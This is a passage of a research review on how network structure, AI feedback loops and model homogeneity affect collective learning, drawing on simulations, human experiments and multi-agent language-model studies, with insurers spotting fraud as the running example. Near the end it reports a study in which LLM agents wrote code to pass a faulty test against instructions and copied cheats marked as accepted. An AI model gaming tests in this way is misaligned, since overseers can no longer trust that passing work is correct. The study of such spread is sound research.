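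Bos and Bosi use the condition to calculate the minimum filtering that a regulator needs. Their formula never requires filtering in a society that would be stable without AI, although they conclude that the minimum rises as AI spreads through such a society. Without AI, stability requires (1 − δ)g < 1, so that people's own repetition doesn't make errors grow without limit. Adding an unfiltered AI replaces g with a weighted average of g and 1. Since 1 − δ is also below 1, the condition still holds. For example, if δ = 0.2 and g = 1.1, the left-hand side is 0.88 without AI and 0.84 if half of all information comes from AI.

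The loop is more dangerous if AI leads people to check less. In an extension of Bos and Bosi's model, people choose how much effort to put into verification, and they choose less when AI content is more common or more distorted. If δ fell from 0.2 to 0.02 in the example, the left-hand side would rise from 0.84 to about 1.03 and errors would grow. An insurer would make this kind of change if it stopped its spot checks because it trusted the AI model.

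### Segregated networks and dominant cores

Segregation leaves Bos and Bosi's stability condition unchanged but makes local differences last longer. If contact is five times as likely within a region as between regions, and the thirty insurers only average each other's estimates, with no AI, each round shrinks the difference between the regions to about 62% of what it was. Less than 1% of the original difference remains after ten rounds. If contact is fifty times as likely within a region, about 61% remains after ten rounds. Bos and Bosi infer that segregated societies need at least as much filtering as less segregated ones to keep distortion below a given limit over a fixed period. Their proof compares upper bounds on the distortion, so it does not show that the actual distortion is larger in segregated societies.

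In these models, lasting differences in belief are a problem because every belief is measured against a fixed truth. In the weak-links model, such differences are useful because the better action changes.

A dominant core also leaves the condition unchanged. Bos and Bosi describe a small group, such as major platforms, that everyone else listens to but that barely listens back. As this core listens less to everyone else, nearly all long-run influence moves to it, and its errors dominate what everyone believes. A regulator with a limited budget therefore achieves more by filtering what reaches the core than by filtering what reaches everyone equally.

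This network looks like the star in the weak-links model, but information flows the other way. A core that sends information but receives none, like the one-way senders in Ying and Sayed's model, would miss whatever the periphery discovered.

### When the truth changes

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people estimate a number that never changes, and all the evidence about it arrives at the start. Their case for slow updating may therefore reverse when the world shifts, because slow updating keeps the consensus close to the AI's first answer, which is then out of date. This reversal is an inference that neither paper proves.

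A small extension shows how serious the delay could be. Suppose the fraud rate suddenly doubles from 8% to 16%, and in every round all insurers receive accurate new evidence about it. They give this evidence a weight of 1 − β and the AI a weight of β. The AI then retrains on their estimates. In each round its error shrinks to a share

ρ + (1 − ρ)β

of its previous size. The second term is there because the training data contain the AI's own outdated answer. The table shows how long the AI takes to halve its error.

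| | Insurers give the AI a weight of 50% | Insurers give the AI a weight of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast updating, ρ = 0.1 | About 1 round | About 7 rounds |
| Slow updating, ρ = 0.99 | About 138 rounds | About 693 rounds |

Reliance, like inertia, slows adaptation. At 90% reliance, even an AI that retrains almost completely in every round takes seven rounds to correct half its error, because most of what it retrains on is its own past output.

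At the critical value of 0.984 from the earlier example, and with 50% reliance, the AI would need about 86 rounds. If a shift came every twenty rounds, an AI slow enough to satisfy the theorem would be out of date almost all the time. However, steady new evidence would make fast updating safer, because people would keep adding information that the AI had not shaped. So the critical value might be lower in a changing world, but nobody can calculate it from the existing model.

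A model that could settle the question would need to combine several features:

- a true value that shifts at a known average rate
- new evidence that keeps arriving and reaches some communities before others
- an AI that retrains on beliefs it has influenced, with the same choices of training weights, reliance and speed
- a score that averages accuracy over time, including the period just after each shift, since a long-run consensus has little meaning if the truth keeps moving

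To cover monoculture, it would also need several AIs whose errors could be more or less alike.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) combines feedback with a moving target in a different setting. Each simulated user has an AI assistant that estimates the user's values with a moving average, while neighbours, experience and the assistant itself change those values. The assistant tries to match the user's values, but it can also pull them towards its own estimate. In contrast, an insurer's AI that checks for forged photographs cannot change whether a photograph is genuine by influencing what people believe.

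Part of the tension between slow updating and tracking change comes from using people's beliefs as training data. In the small extension, an AI that retrained directly on the new evidence would multiply its error by ρ in each round, however much the insurers relied on it. With ρ = 0.1, it would remove 90% of its error in one round, even if the insurers gave it a weight of 90%. To do this, the insurers would retrain the AI often on the results of random spot checks and give little weight to old claims that nobody had investigated.

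## Simulations and experiments with human groups

The weak-links theorems describe agents who compare two payoffs without error. Simulations can give agents harder problems, and experiments can replace them with people. Most of these studies test whether a group with few or occasional links finds better solutions to a problem that stays the same. Few studies change the problem during the task. James March's 1991 simulation did, and so did the experiments with people in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020).

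### Newcomers in a changing organisation

March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* simulates an organisation of 50 people trying to learn 30 facts about the world. The organisation has a shared code, which works like a staff manual. In each period, members adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code adopts beliefs from members who are right more often than it is. If the facts never change, the organisation ends up knowing more when its members learn from the code slowly. Fast learners soon copy the code's errors, and then no member's beliefs are more accurate than the code's.

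March then lets the facts change at random. Once everyone agrees with the code, the organisation stops learning and its knowledge goes out of date. For example, if each fact has a 2% chance of reversing each period, an organisation that starts right about everything and learns nothing more will be right about 56% of the facts after 50 periods.

A moderate rate of staff turnover prevents this decay. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but some of them are right about things that the code has wrong. In a group of AI deployments, a different vendor's model might have the same effect, but a fresh copy of the same model could not, because it would bring the same beliefs as the copies already there. March's organisation has no separate communities, so his result supports a steady supply of outside views rather than weak links.

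### Slow networks on hard problems

David Lazer and Allan Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) reports the best-known simulation in favour of slow communication. It has 100 agents, each with a solution of 20 zeros and ones, so there are about a million possible solutions. How much each digit adds to a solution's score depends on several other digits, so a change that helps one agent may hurt another. Researchers call such a problem rugged because it has many peaks, which are solutions that no single change can improve even though better ones exist.

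Each agent copies its best neighbour if that neighbour has a better solution. Otherwise it tries changing one digit and keeps the change if it helps. Fully connected groups were ahead at first but ended up with worse solutions than groups arranged in a line. When everyone can see everyone else, they all copy the first good solution and abandon the others, some of which might have led to better ones.

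Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in 2007 with noisy evidence. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better and sees the results of a few colleagues. If a run of bad luck convinces everyone that the new drug is worse, they all stop prescribing it and never find out that they were wrong.

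In Zollman's groups of three to ten, doctors who shared all their results agreed sooner, but doctors who shared with only two neighbours were more likely to settle on the better drug. As in Hedden and Raghavan's bandit simulation, limited sharing helps because an unlucky batch of results reaches fewer people.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times each. They varied the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of patients per doctor per round from one to 6,000, and the number of doctors from four to 100. Fewer links helped only when there were few doctors, small batches of patients and a tiny difference between the drugs. In easier conditions, fewer links only slowed the doctors down.

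Zollman's original setting was extremely hard because the options differed by only 0.1 percentage points. It takes about 250,000 patients before a difference that small is as large as one standard deviation of chance variation, compared with 100 patients for a difference of five points. An insurer comparing two ways of checking repair bills would usually be closer to the five-point case, unless fraud was very rare.

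The drugs in these simulations never change. Sparse links can keep doctors trying the new drug for longer, but if it improved after they had all given it up, no network would help, because there would be no new results to share.

### A hundred researchers and one AI adviser

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, Cognitive Science Society, 2025) adds an AI adviser to Lazer and Friedman's problem. In each round, each of 100 simulated researchers has a 25% chance of learning from others and otherwise tries changing one digit. Some of those who want to learn from others ask the AI instead of their colleagues. This share is set at 25% or 75%, so each researcher consults the AI in about 6% or 19% of rounds on average.

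The shared version of the AI picks one of the ten best current solutions at random and passes on the last four digits of that solution, regardless of who asks. Researchers use the advice only if it improves their own solution. A community using this AI improved quickly and then got stuck on a mediocre solution. Its researchers' solutions also became alike faster than without AI, and more frequent queries made this worse.

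The personalised version tries all 16 settings of the last four digits on the researcher's own solution and recommends the best one. When researchers asked it rarely, their community did better than any other and stayed about as varied as one without AI. Researchers who asked it often also got stuck, because it can change only four of the 20 digits. After a while it has nothing new to recommend, and asking it wastes a round.

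At the higher rate, a mixed community in which only half the researchers could use the personalised AI did best. The AI helped those researchers find improvements early, while the others kept experimenting and shared their findings.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested an AI that replaces researchers' experiments instead of their conversations with each other. In this test, the community with the shared AI always did worst. When researchers consulted the AI in place of 75% of their experiments, even the personalised version left them worse off than no AI. On a much more rugged problem, however, frequent use of the personalised AI helped.

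These results are weaker evidence for personalisation than they appear, because the personalised AI differs from the shared one in two ways. It gives different answers to different people, and it can search for new solutions, while the shared AI only repeats part of what somebody has already found. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same ability to search. This objection applies less to the result for the mixed community, where everyone who had an AI had the same kind. That result suggests that keeping some people off the AI can protect exploration, though the simulation doesn't test whether those people would notice a shift.

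### An experiment that favoured fast networks

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the case for slow networks with people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012) and found that faster networks did better. Groups of 16 searched a map for oil over 15 rounds, a task that researchers have since also given to language models. Each player could see where three others had drilled and what they had earned. Groups earned more when their network let information reach everyone in fewer steps.

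The map helps to explain why. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) reuses its design, a grid of 100 by 100 squares with one narrow main peak among many smaller bumps. It reports that only about 38 of the 10,000 squares lie within two standard deviations of the main peak's centre. A group of 16 makes 240 guesses in 15 rounds. If all of these were random, at least one would land in that small area about 60% of the time. Finding the main peak therefore depends a lot on luck, and once someone has found it, the group gains by hearing about it quickly.

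A player who has copied a mediocre location can also drill anywhere on the map in the next round. Copying too early does less harm when starting again is this easy.

### Discoveries that build on each other

Starting again was much harder in the experiment reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016). Groups of six students had 72 trials to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. In each trial, a player combined three ingredients and received a score. Certain combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which led to better combinations and further ingredients. Discoveries followed two separate lines, A and B. After the third step on each line, players could progress only by combining ingredients from both.

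In twelve of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. Each of the other twelve was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three trials and then returned to their own pair for three.

| Share of groups that completed | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| The first three steps of line A | 50% | 91.7% |
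| The first three steps of line B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven of the twelve partly connected groups completed both lines, and none of the fully connected groups did. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups led early on but stopped finding better remedies after 35 trials on average. By then they had advanced along one line, and anyone who went back to start the other would have earned less for some time.

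This is close to what the weak-links theory describes, but here the benefit comes from combining two discoveries, whereas in the theory one action replaces another. The remedy scores also never changed. Derex and Boyd add that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory risk losing skills altogether, which their experiment left out. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) therefore conclude that an intermediate level of separation is best.

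Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found an advantage for sparse networks among 180 data scientists. Participants had 15 rounds to choose the variables for a statistical model, such as one predicting a company's weekly sales. Each of the eight trials compared a fully connected group with a group in which people saw only their four nearest neighbours' solutions. Seven trials used groups of ten and one used groups of twenty. To keep the amount of information equal, people in the fully connected groups saw only the four best solutions.

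The sparse group outperformed the fully connected group in all eight trials. Its best solution was 20% better on average, and in four trials it found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but people in the fully connected groups mostly tried small changes to the same model.

The rules of the competition made early agreement unusually harmful. Participants could change only one variable at a time, and the software reversed any change that made the model worse. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to reproduce Lazer and Friedman's assumptions. Their experiment shows that the simulated effect also occurs with people who have to follow those rules, but people who can accept a temporary loss might avoid it.

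### Contact every third round

*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested something like a weak link by varying how often people could see each other's work. Groups of three had 17 rounds to find the shortest route they could through 25 cities. In some groups, members saw each other's routes every round; in others, every third round; and in the rest, never.

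| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

After adjusting for differences among problems and among players, the odds of finding the shortest route with constant contact were about 41% of the odds with occasional contact. Occasional contact was not reliably better than no contact for finding the shortest route. But the average route was clearly better with occasional contact than with none, and about as good as with constant contact.

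Even the player with the best route in a group improved more in rounds with contact, although they had no better route to copy. The other players' routes were worse overall but contained some good sections. After two rounds apart, players had more of these sections to borrow.

The benefit largely disappeared when Bernstein and colleagues let players save their best route and reload it with one click. Players with this feature tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials. Software normally saves what has worked, so an insurer's AI system that looks up successful past cases might explore less for the same reason, even if it rarely receives information from other insurers.

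### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in how hard it was to leave a mediocre solution, which depended on the task and on the rules.

| Experiment | How someone who was stuck could move on | Which groups did best |
|---|---|---|
| Mason and Watts | Drill anywhere on the map | Better connected |
| Derex and Boyd | Return to an earlier step and earn less for a while | Partly connected |
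| Bernstein and colleagues | Draw a different route | Occasional contact |
| Brackbill and Centola | Change one variable, but keep only improvements | Sparsely connected |

How well a network performs also depends on what its members take from each other. Akçakır and colleagues simulated groups of 16 agents on a map like Mason and Watts's. Each agent had one of 100 skills, which let it see a few promising squares that others would miss. It could copy a neighbour's position or collaborate by asking what its neighbours would try in its place. A line did better than a fully connected group when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. A fully connected group did well on both its best and its average solution if its members collaborated first and copied later.

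Akçakır and colleagues cite simulations that suggest another explanation, in which slow networks did better when people copied the most successful person they could see, and fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution. The kind of information people are looking for may also matter. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) found that in networks of 16 people, tight clusters led people to gather more varied facts but propose less varied theories. When a new fraud appears, a network that helps insurers collect unusual claims might therefore be poor for working out what those claims have in common.

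Whether fully connected or sparse groups do better can depend on the length of the task. After the first round of Brackbill and Centola's competitions, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the sparse ones. The sparse groups won because they had 14 more rounds to catch up.

When conditions keep changing, a group has only the time between shifts to find a good solution. Suppose a fully connected group reaches 60% of the best possible payoff immediately after a shift and stays there, while a sparse group starts from zero and improves steadily to 100% over ten rounds. The sparse group overtakes the other after six rounds, but its average payoff since the shift catches up only after 12.5 rounds. If shifts came every eight rounds, the fully connected group would do better overall, even though the sparse group would be ahead at the end of every period. An experiment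 that reported only final scores would not show the fully connected group's overall advantage.

### When the quality of information changes midway

The experiments by Almaatouq and colleagues come closest to testing how a group responds to change. Participants in groups of 12 looked at scatter plots and estimated how strongly two quantities were correlated. In each round, everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some people got clear plots and others got plots with few points or misleading outliers. Nobody knew how good their plot was compared with the others. The experimenters kept the quality of each person's plots the same for the first ten rounds, then reassigned the qualities at round 11 and kept them fixed for the last ten.

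The first experiment had 719 participants. Some worked alone, some had three fixed neighbours, and some saw everyone's scores after each round and could then choose up to three people to follow. Individual errors were 17% smaller among people who could choose than among those with fixed neighbours, and the error of the group's average estimate was 18% smaller. In the last five rounds of each half, after people had time to find good sources, the reductions were 36% and 40%.

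People mostly chose to follow those with the best scores, so the networks became centred on a few well-informed members. After the change at round 11, the networks spread out slightly and then became centred on different people.

A second experiment, with 702 participants, showed how much this depended on feedback. Everyone in a network could choose whom to follow, but some saw all the scores, some saw only their own, and some saw none. Seeing all the scores reduced individual errors by 20% compared with seeing only one's own. Seeing one's own score instead of none made a clear difference only in the last five rounds of each half.

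These results support letting people change their links more than they support keeping links weak. Almaatouq and colleagues' simulations suggest that the best speed for this rewiring depends on how often conditions change. Fast rewiring suits frequent changes, but when changes are rare, slower rewiring eventually gives smaller errors because people have longer to learn who is reliable.

However, the change at round 11 affected who had good information, whereas a new kind of fraud would make a previously correct method wrong for everyone. Participants in the first experiment also saw how well they had done after every round, so they could easily notice a drop in accuracy, but an insurer that pays a forged claim gets no such score. Since everyone could see all the scores, the experiment does not test whether slow contact between separate communities would have helped.

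### Weak links and new jobs

The largest experiment on weak ties took place on LinkedIn, a professional network. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (2022), by Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues, analysed random variations in the algorithm that suggests new contacts to users. The experiments covered more than 20 million people over five years. In that time, they formed two billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs.

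Rajkumar and colleagues found that weaker ties led to more job changes, as Granovetter's theory predicts, but the pattern depended on how they measured tie strength. When they measured it by the number of contacts two people had in common, moderately weak ties helped most, and both very strong and very weak ties helped less. When they measured it by how often two people interacted, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties were more useful in more digital industries, and strong ties were more useful in less digital ones.

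The second measure is closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues mean by a weak link, but job finding is only a distant test of their model. An applicant needs to hear about a vacancy only once and doesn't have to give up an established practice to act on it. The outcome is also one person's new job, which somebody else might otherwise have got. The experiment did not measure whether a whole group moved to a better action after the world changed.

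### What people had that copies lack

Sparse networks helped in these studies because group members were already trying different approaches. Lazer and Friedman's agents began with random solutions, Zollman's doctors with random beliefs, and Brackbill and Centola's data scientists with different statistical models. Copies of one AI model don't start with that variety.

In three of the five partly connected groups that failed in Derex and Boyd's experiment, all three pairs had happened to follow the same line of discovery, so the visitors had nothing new to share. If each pair chooses between two lines by tossing a coin, all three will choose the same one a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of twelve. If the pairs were copies of one model that each had a 90% chance of choosing line A, all three would choose the same line about 73% of the time, however long they were kept apart.

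Collaboration would suffer too. In Akçakır and colleagues' main simulations, an agent in a fully connected group sees about one square beyond those next to it by using its own skill, and about 14 more by using the skills of its 15 neighbours. If all 16 agents had the same skill, they would learn nothing by asking each other and could use their links only to copy.

Copies of the same model could still have some of the variety found in these experiments. Almaatouq and colleagues' participants differed in reliability mainly because they saw different plots. Forty insurers using the same model also see different claims, and some will have better photographs or more thorough investigators than others. They could learn to follow whichever insurer's spot checks had recently been most useful.

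Participants whose first estimates were accurate tended to stick to them, while those who were wrong gave more weight to what others thought. Good estimates therefore had more influence even when nobody saw any scores. This advantage, too, might not carry over to AI models, because copies with the same blind spot could all be equally confident in the same wrong answer.

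## Experiments with groups of language models

Copies of one model can start with very little variety. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated Mason and Watts's oil-drilling game with 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It used the same eight networks and much the same rules, on a map of 101 by 101 squares. The prompt didn't say where to begin, but in 480 games, 7,677 of the 7,680 first choices were the square in the exact centre.

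### Sixteen players on one square

The centre is a sensible first guess for a single player, because no other square is closer on average to the rest of the map. When 16 players all choose it, 15 of the guesses are wasted because everyone learns the payoff of the same square. The effective number of learners in that first round is therefore one, even though the players have not yet communicated.

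He and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt for the first round, telling each copy to pick its first square at random. This raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.44 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The choice of network mattered much less. Its effect varied by less than 3 points for every type of software agent they tested.

With the default prompt, the network had no detectable effect. With random starts, payoffs fell by 1.37 points for each extra step between the average pair of players, a difference of about 2.3 points between the best- and worst-connected networks. So the network began to matter once the copies had different information to share, and the better-connected networks did better, as they had with people. More rugged maps did not favour sparse networks either.

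The variety from the random starts didn't last. By the final round, the copies were on average only two or three squares apart, and the network no longer affected their payoffs.

| Players | Games in which someone found the main peak | Moves that landed near a neighbour's last position | Average distance between players in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with the default prompt | 25–54%, depending on the map | 77% | 2–3 squares |
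| Copies told to start at random | 62–76% | 86% | 2–3 squares |
| Bayesian agents | 91–99% | 74–75% | 2–3 squares |
| People | Not comparable, because the maps differed | 54% | 10 squares |

The third column measures copying roughly, by counting any move within three squares of where a neighbour had just been. Two instances of a model that reason alike can therefore be counted as copying even when neither responds to the other's moves. Among model players with the default prompt, how often a player copied was only weakly correlated with how much it earned (0.25, compared with 0.69 for people).

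The Bayesian agents are ordinary statistical programs. They use the payoffs seen so far to estimate each square's payoff and the uncertainty of that estimate, then choose the square with the best combination of the two. The correlation for them was 0.87 to 0.90. They also ended up in one place, which suits a map that never changes. But once an agent has seen the maximum payoff of 100, it stays on that square for good, so it would keep drilling there even if the oil moved.

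He and colleagues tested only one language model, which is well behind the current frontier, with one basic prompt. But some other models also tend to start in the same place. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4.1 chose between two options labelled X and Y, and nearly always tried X first.

### Stubborn copies can still drift apart

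Copies that start with the same choice may still make different choices later if they get different results. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers over 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt showed each peer's record so far and reminded the model that a peer with few attempts might be worth trying again.

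Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 times. They usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others but often did the same. In a later experiment, GPT-5 worked with three smaller models on difficult science questions and consulted the same one in 294 of 297 interactions, so it hardly tried the other two. The three may have been about equally useful, in which case this habit may have done little harm.

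This stubbornness is bad for a single agent, but it could help a group. The runs in the first experiment started from the same model and prompt, yet some ended up committed to one peer and some to the other, largely because of luck in the first few rounds. A population of such copies would keep both options in use for a long time, as the leaves of a star network do. Forty insurers using one model could diverge in the same way if their first few spot checks turned out differently. This is an inference from separate runs, since Choi and colleagues did not link the copies in that experiment. The inference also fails if the copies pool their results from the start, because they would then all see the same early results.

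The leaves would be useful only if other agents consulted them, and the same stubbornness makes agents less likely to do so. Choi and colleagues gave ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B different documents, only two of which were relevant to any given question. The copies holding the relevant documents changed from one question to the next. Even when told to balance exploration and exploitation, the copies tended to keep consulting the same peer, and they did worse than copies that picked a peer at random.

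In a test with two peers whose success rates were 60% and 40%, Qwen2.5-7B ended up mostly using the worse peer in 50% of runs. This fell to 23.3% when the prompt included a standard formula that gives a bonus to less-tested options, and to zero when a separate program calculated the scores and showed them to the model. An insurer could therefore get its system to explore without changing the model, by letting ordinary software decide which claims to check.

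Language models can also change their choices too much. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied groups that had to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. People changed their numbers less and less as the group got close, while language models kept changing theirs and often overcorrected. For example, if ten agents learn that their total is 20 too low and each adds 20, the total becomes 180 too high. Feedback may explain the difference from Choi and colleagues' result. These groups were told in every round that their total was wrong, whereas an agent that has settled on a mediocre peer mostly sees that peer succeed. Copies of a model might therefore all react at once to a shift that causes obvious errors, but might not react at all if the old action still looks acceptable.

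### What instructions and memory change

Giving copies different roles is an obvious way to make them behave differently. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with small groups of agents, most of them using DeepSeek-V3, that discussed a research topic and then wrote a proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics for each arrangement. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different proposals would contain as much variety as the whole set.

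In one series, 50 groups of three agents had no contact with each other and produced an average score of 3.09 per topic, so isolation alone did not make the groups differ much. The absolute score calls for some caution, because proposals on the same topic always have something in common and there were no human groups for comparison. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the score only to 3.32.

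Assigning roles to the agents can widen or narrow the range of ideas, depending on how the agents talk to each other. In the main experiment, which pooled all the topics, groups of agents playing first-year doctoral students scored 8.08 for variety, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to authority and expertise. In groups with a leader, about 61% of sessions contained replies that opened by agreeing with or building on an earlier speaker, and fewer than 1% contained replies that opened with an objection. But in another test, where three agents spoke in turn and saw the whole discussion, agents playing senior researchers scored higher than those playing students, at 3.13 against 2.24 per topic.

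Chen and colleagues recommend having agents write alone before a discussion to preserve their independence. In their main experiment, this produced the most variety at the start of the discussion. In the test with senior researchers, however, it reduced the variety of the final proposals from 3.13 to 2.67, with a drop in all 20 topics. With students it made no clear difference. The drop may have occurred because copies answering the same question alone tend to give the same first answers, as the players on the map did. An agent that has read the others' ideas can avoid repeating them.

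Experience can produce more lasting differences than a role does, if the agents remember it. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five copies of a model play a game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Cleaning itself earns nothing, and the agents had to find out which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. Each team played five trials on the same map, and each member kept private notes from one trial to the next.

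In the first trial, most teams shared the cleaning fairly widely. In later trials, nearly every model's team left it to fewer and fewer members while the rest picked apples. One agent noted that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Copies of Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful model, also watched which tools the others carried and chose different ones. So agents with the same weights and prompt took on different jobs.

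This result is more encouraging for the weak-links theory than the map game's, but total cleaning and earnings both fell in later trials in the teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and two other models. Agents can leave exploration to others, as they can with cleaning, so a group of copies may end up with no agent checking for new kinds of fraud.

### When links carry the wrong lesson

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, studied links that show other agents' actions but not their earnings, unlike the links in the weak-links model. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played six games of 20 rounds each. Every agent received a short anonymous summary of the group's last result, and some could also see the past actions of specific other agents.

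More links between agents helped or made no difference in games where copying the majority was broadly good for the group, but tended to make the group worse off in games where each agent gained by doing something that hurt the others. For example, when agents could contribute to a common fund or keep their money, the group did best with no links, because agents who saw low contributions lowered their own.

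Ilami and Heydari then compared four networks with 40 links each. One was modular, with two tightly connected communities joined by a narrow bridge. Groups on this network earned the least in all three games in which private and group interests conflicted, 13% to 33% less than groups on the best network. In the other three games, the choice of network made little difference. They favor the explanation that each community settles into a bad habit and gets too little information from the other to correct it.

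This result is little evidence about how groups discover a new action, although a modular network resembles the islands in the weak-links model. An agent that saw a different action across the bridge could not see whether that action earned a higher reward. The one game about discovery had a fixed answer, and every agent could see the best reward found so far in the summary, so links could add almost no information. The bridge was also open in every round. The experiment used one small model, with 12 runs for each combination of game and network.

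There is better evidence that links that change over time help groups make discoveries. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Groups whose links changed during the game did better than fully connected groups, much as Derex and Boyd had found with people. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, attributes this to agents exploring widely before they pool what they know. The game's recipes never change, so the result concerns initial discovery.

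Links between agents can also spread an action that only appears to work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing a program just to pass that test. Agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

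Vaid next placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so its spread depended heavily on the task.

Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours mostly saw each other too. The experiment was too small to establish this difference. If it is real, separation slowed the spread of a bad habit here, while in Ilami and Heydari's games it made bad habits worse. Both results can be true because the effect of separation depends on how a habit starts. A habit that starts with one agent spreads more slowly when connections between communities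 are narrow. A habit that every copy is inclined to adopt, such as a blind spot that comes from shared weights, can start in all the communities at once, and then separation only keeps them from correcting each other.

Slow links might also leave time for a warning. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had not been marked as accepted in the record, compared with 82% if it had. Insurers that shared a new claims procedure only after an audit would get some of this protection, though good procedures would also spread more slowly.

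How long the lesson lasted depended on memory. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents who had not. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. An insurer that restarts its system with a short summary may therefore erase most of what made that system different from other insurers' systems, good or bad.

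### Mixed teams against single-model teams

Each of these networks linked copies of a single model. Vaid's other tests suggest that mixing models could change what spreads. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. But a mixed network might not reliably stop cheating from spreading. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

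Chen and colleagues compared single-model groups with mixed groups of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all playing first-year students. On the same 20 topics, the mixed groups scored 3.40 for variety, compared with 2.75 for groups of only DeepSeek-V3, and scored higher on 19 topics. Another comparison on five topics found a gain for expert roles but none for students, although it used fewer sessions per topic, which tends to lower the score. Neither comparison included groups of only GPT-4o or only Claude Sonnet 4, so the mixed groups may have done better because one of those models writes more varied proposals rather than because the models were mixed.

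More variety also doesn't necessarily improve results. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) had models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families answer mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions together. Mixing the models brought only modest and inconsistent gains. Accuracy rose much more when the most reliable agents had the most influence, and it fell with repeated discussion when the least reliable agents had the most influence. A core that used answers from leaves like these would need a way to identify the reliable ones.

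Agents may also discount a report because it comes from a different model. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a central agent received answers from two branches, one running the same model as the agent and one running a different model. It agreed more often with the branch that shared its model. Mixed groups also took longer to agree. Slower agreement would preserve differences between communities but might stop a discovery from spreading between them.

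Adding a second model helps only if that model is good enough. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tests pairs of agents on coordination problems like those in *The Symmetry Trap*. All the standard methods did better when the second agent ran a capable model from another family, but none improved significantly when it ran a weaker model from the same family.

*OpenSocialJax* shows how much the value of a mixed team depends on the task. Guo and colleagues put Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and three open-weight models in one team of five. In the river game, this team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. The Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning as two other agents almost stopped cleaning, and the Claude agent earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies.

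In a second game, players didn't have to clean anything, but apples grew back only if they left some on the trees. Copies of Claude kept apples growing much longer than other teams did. In the mixed team, the Claude agent soon concluded that the others would take whatever it left, and the team stripped the orchard as quickly as the weaker models did.

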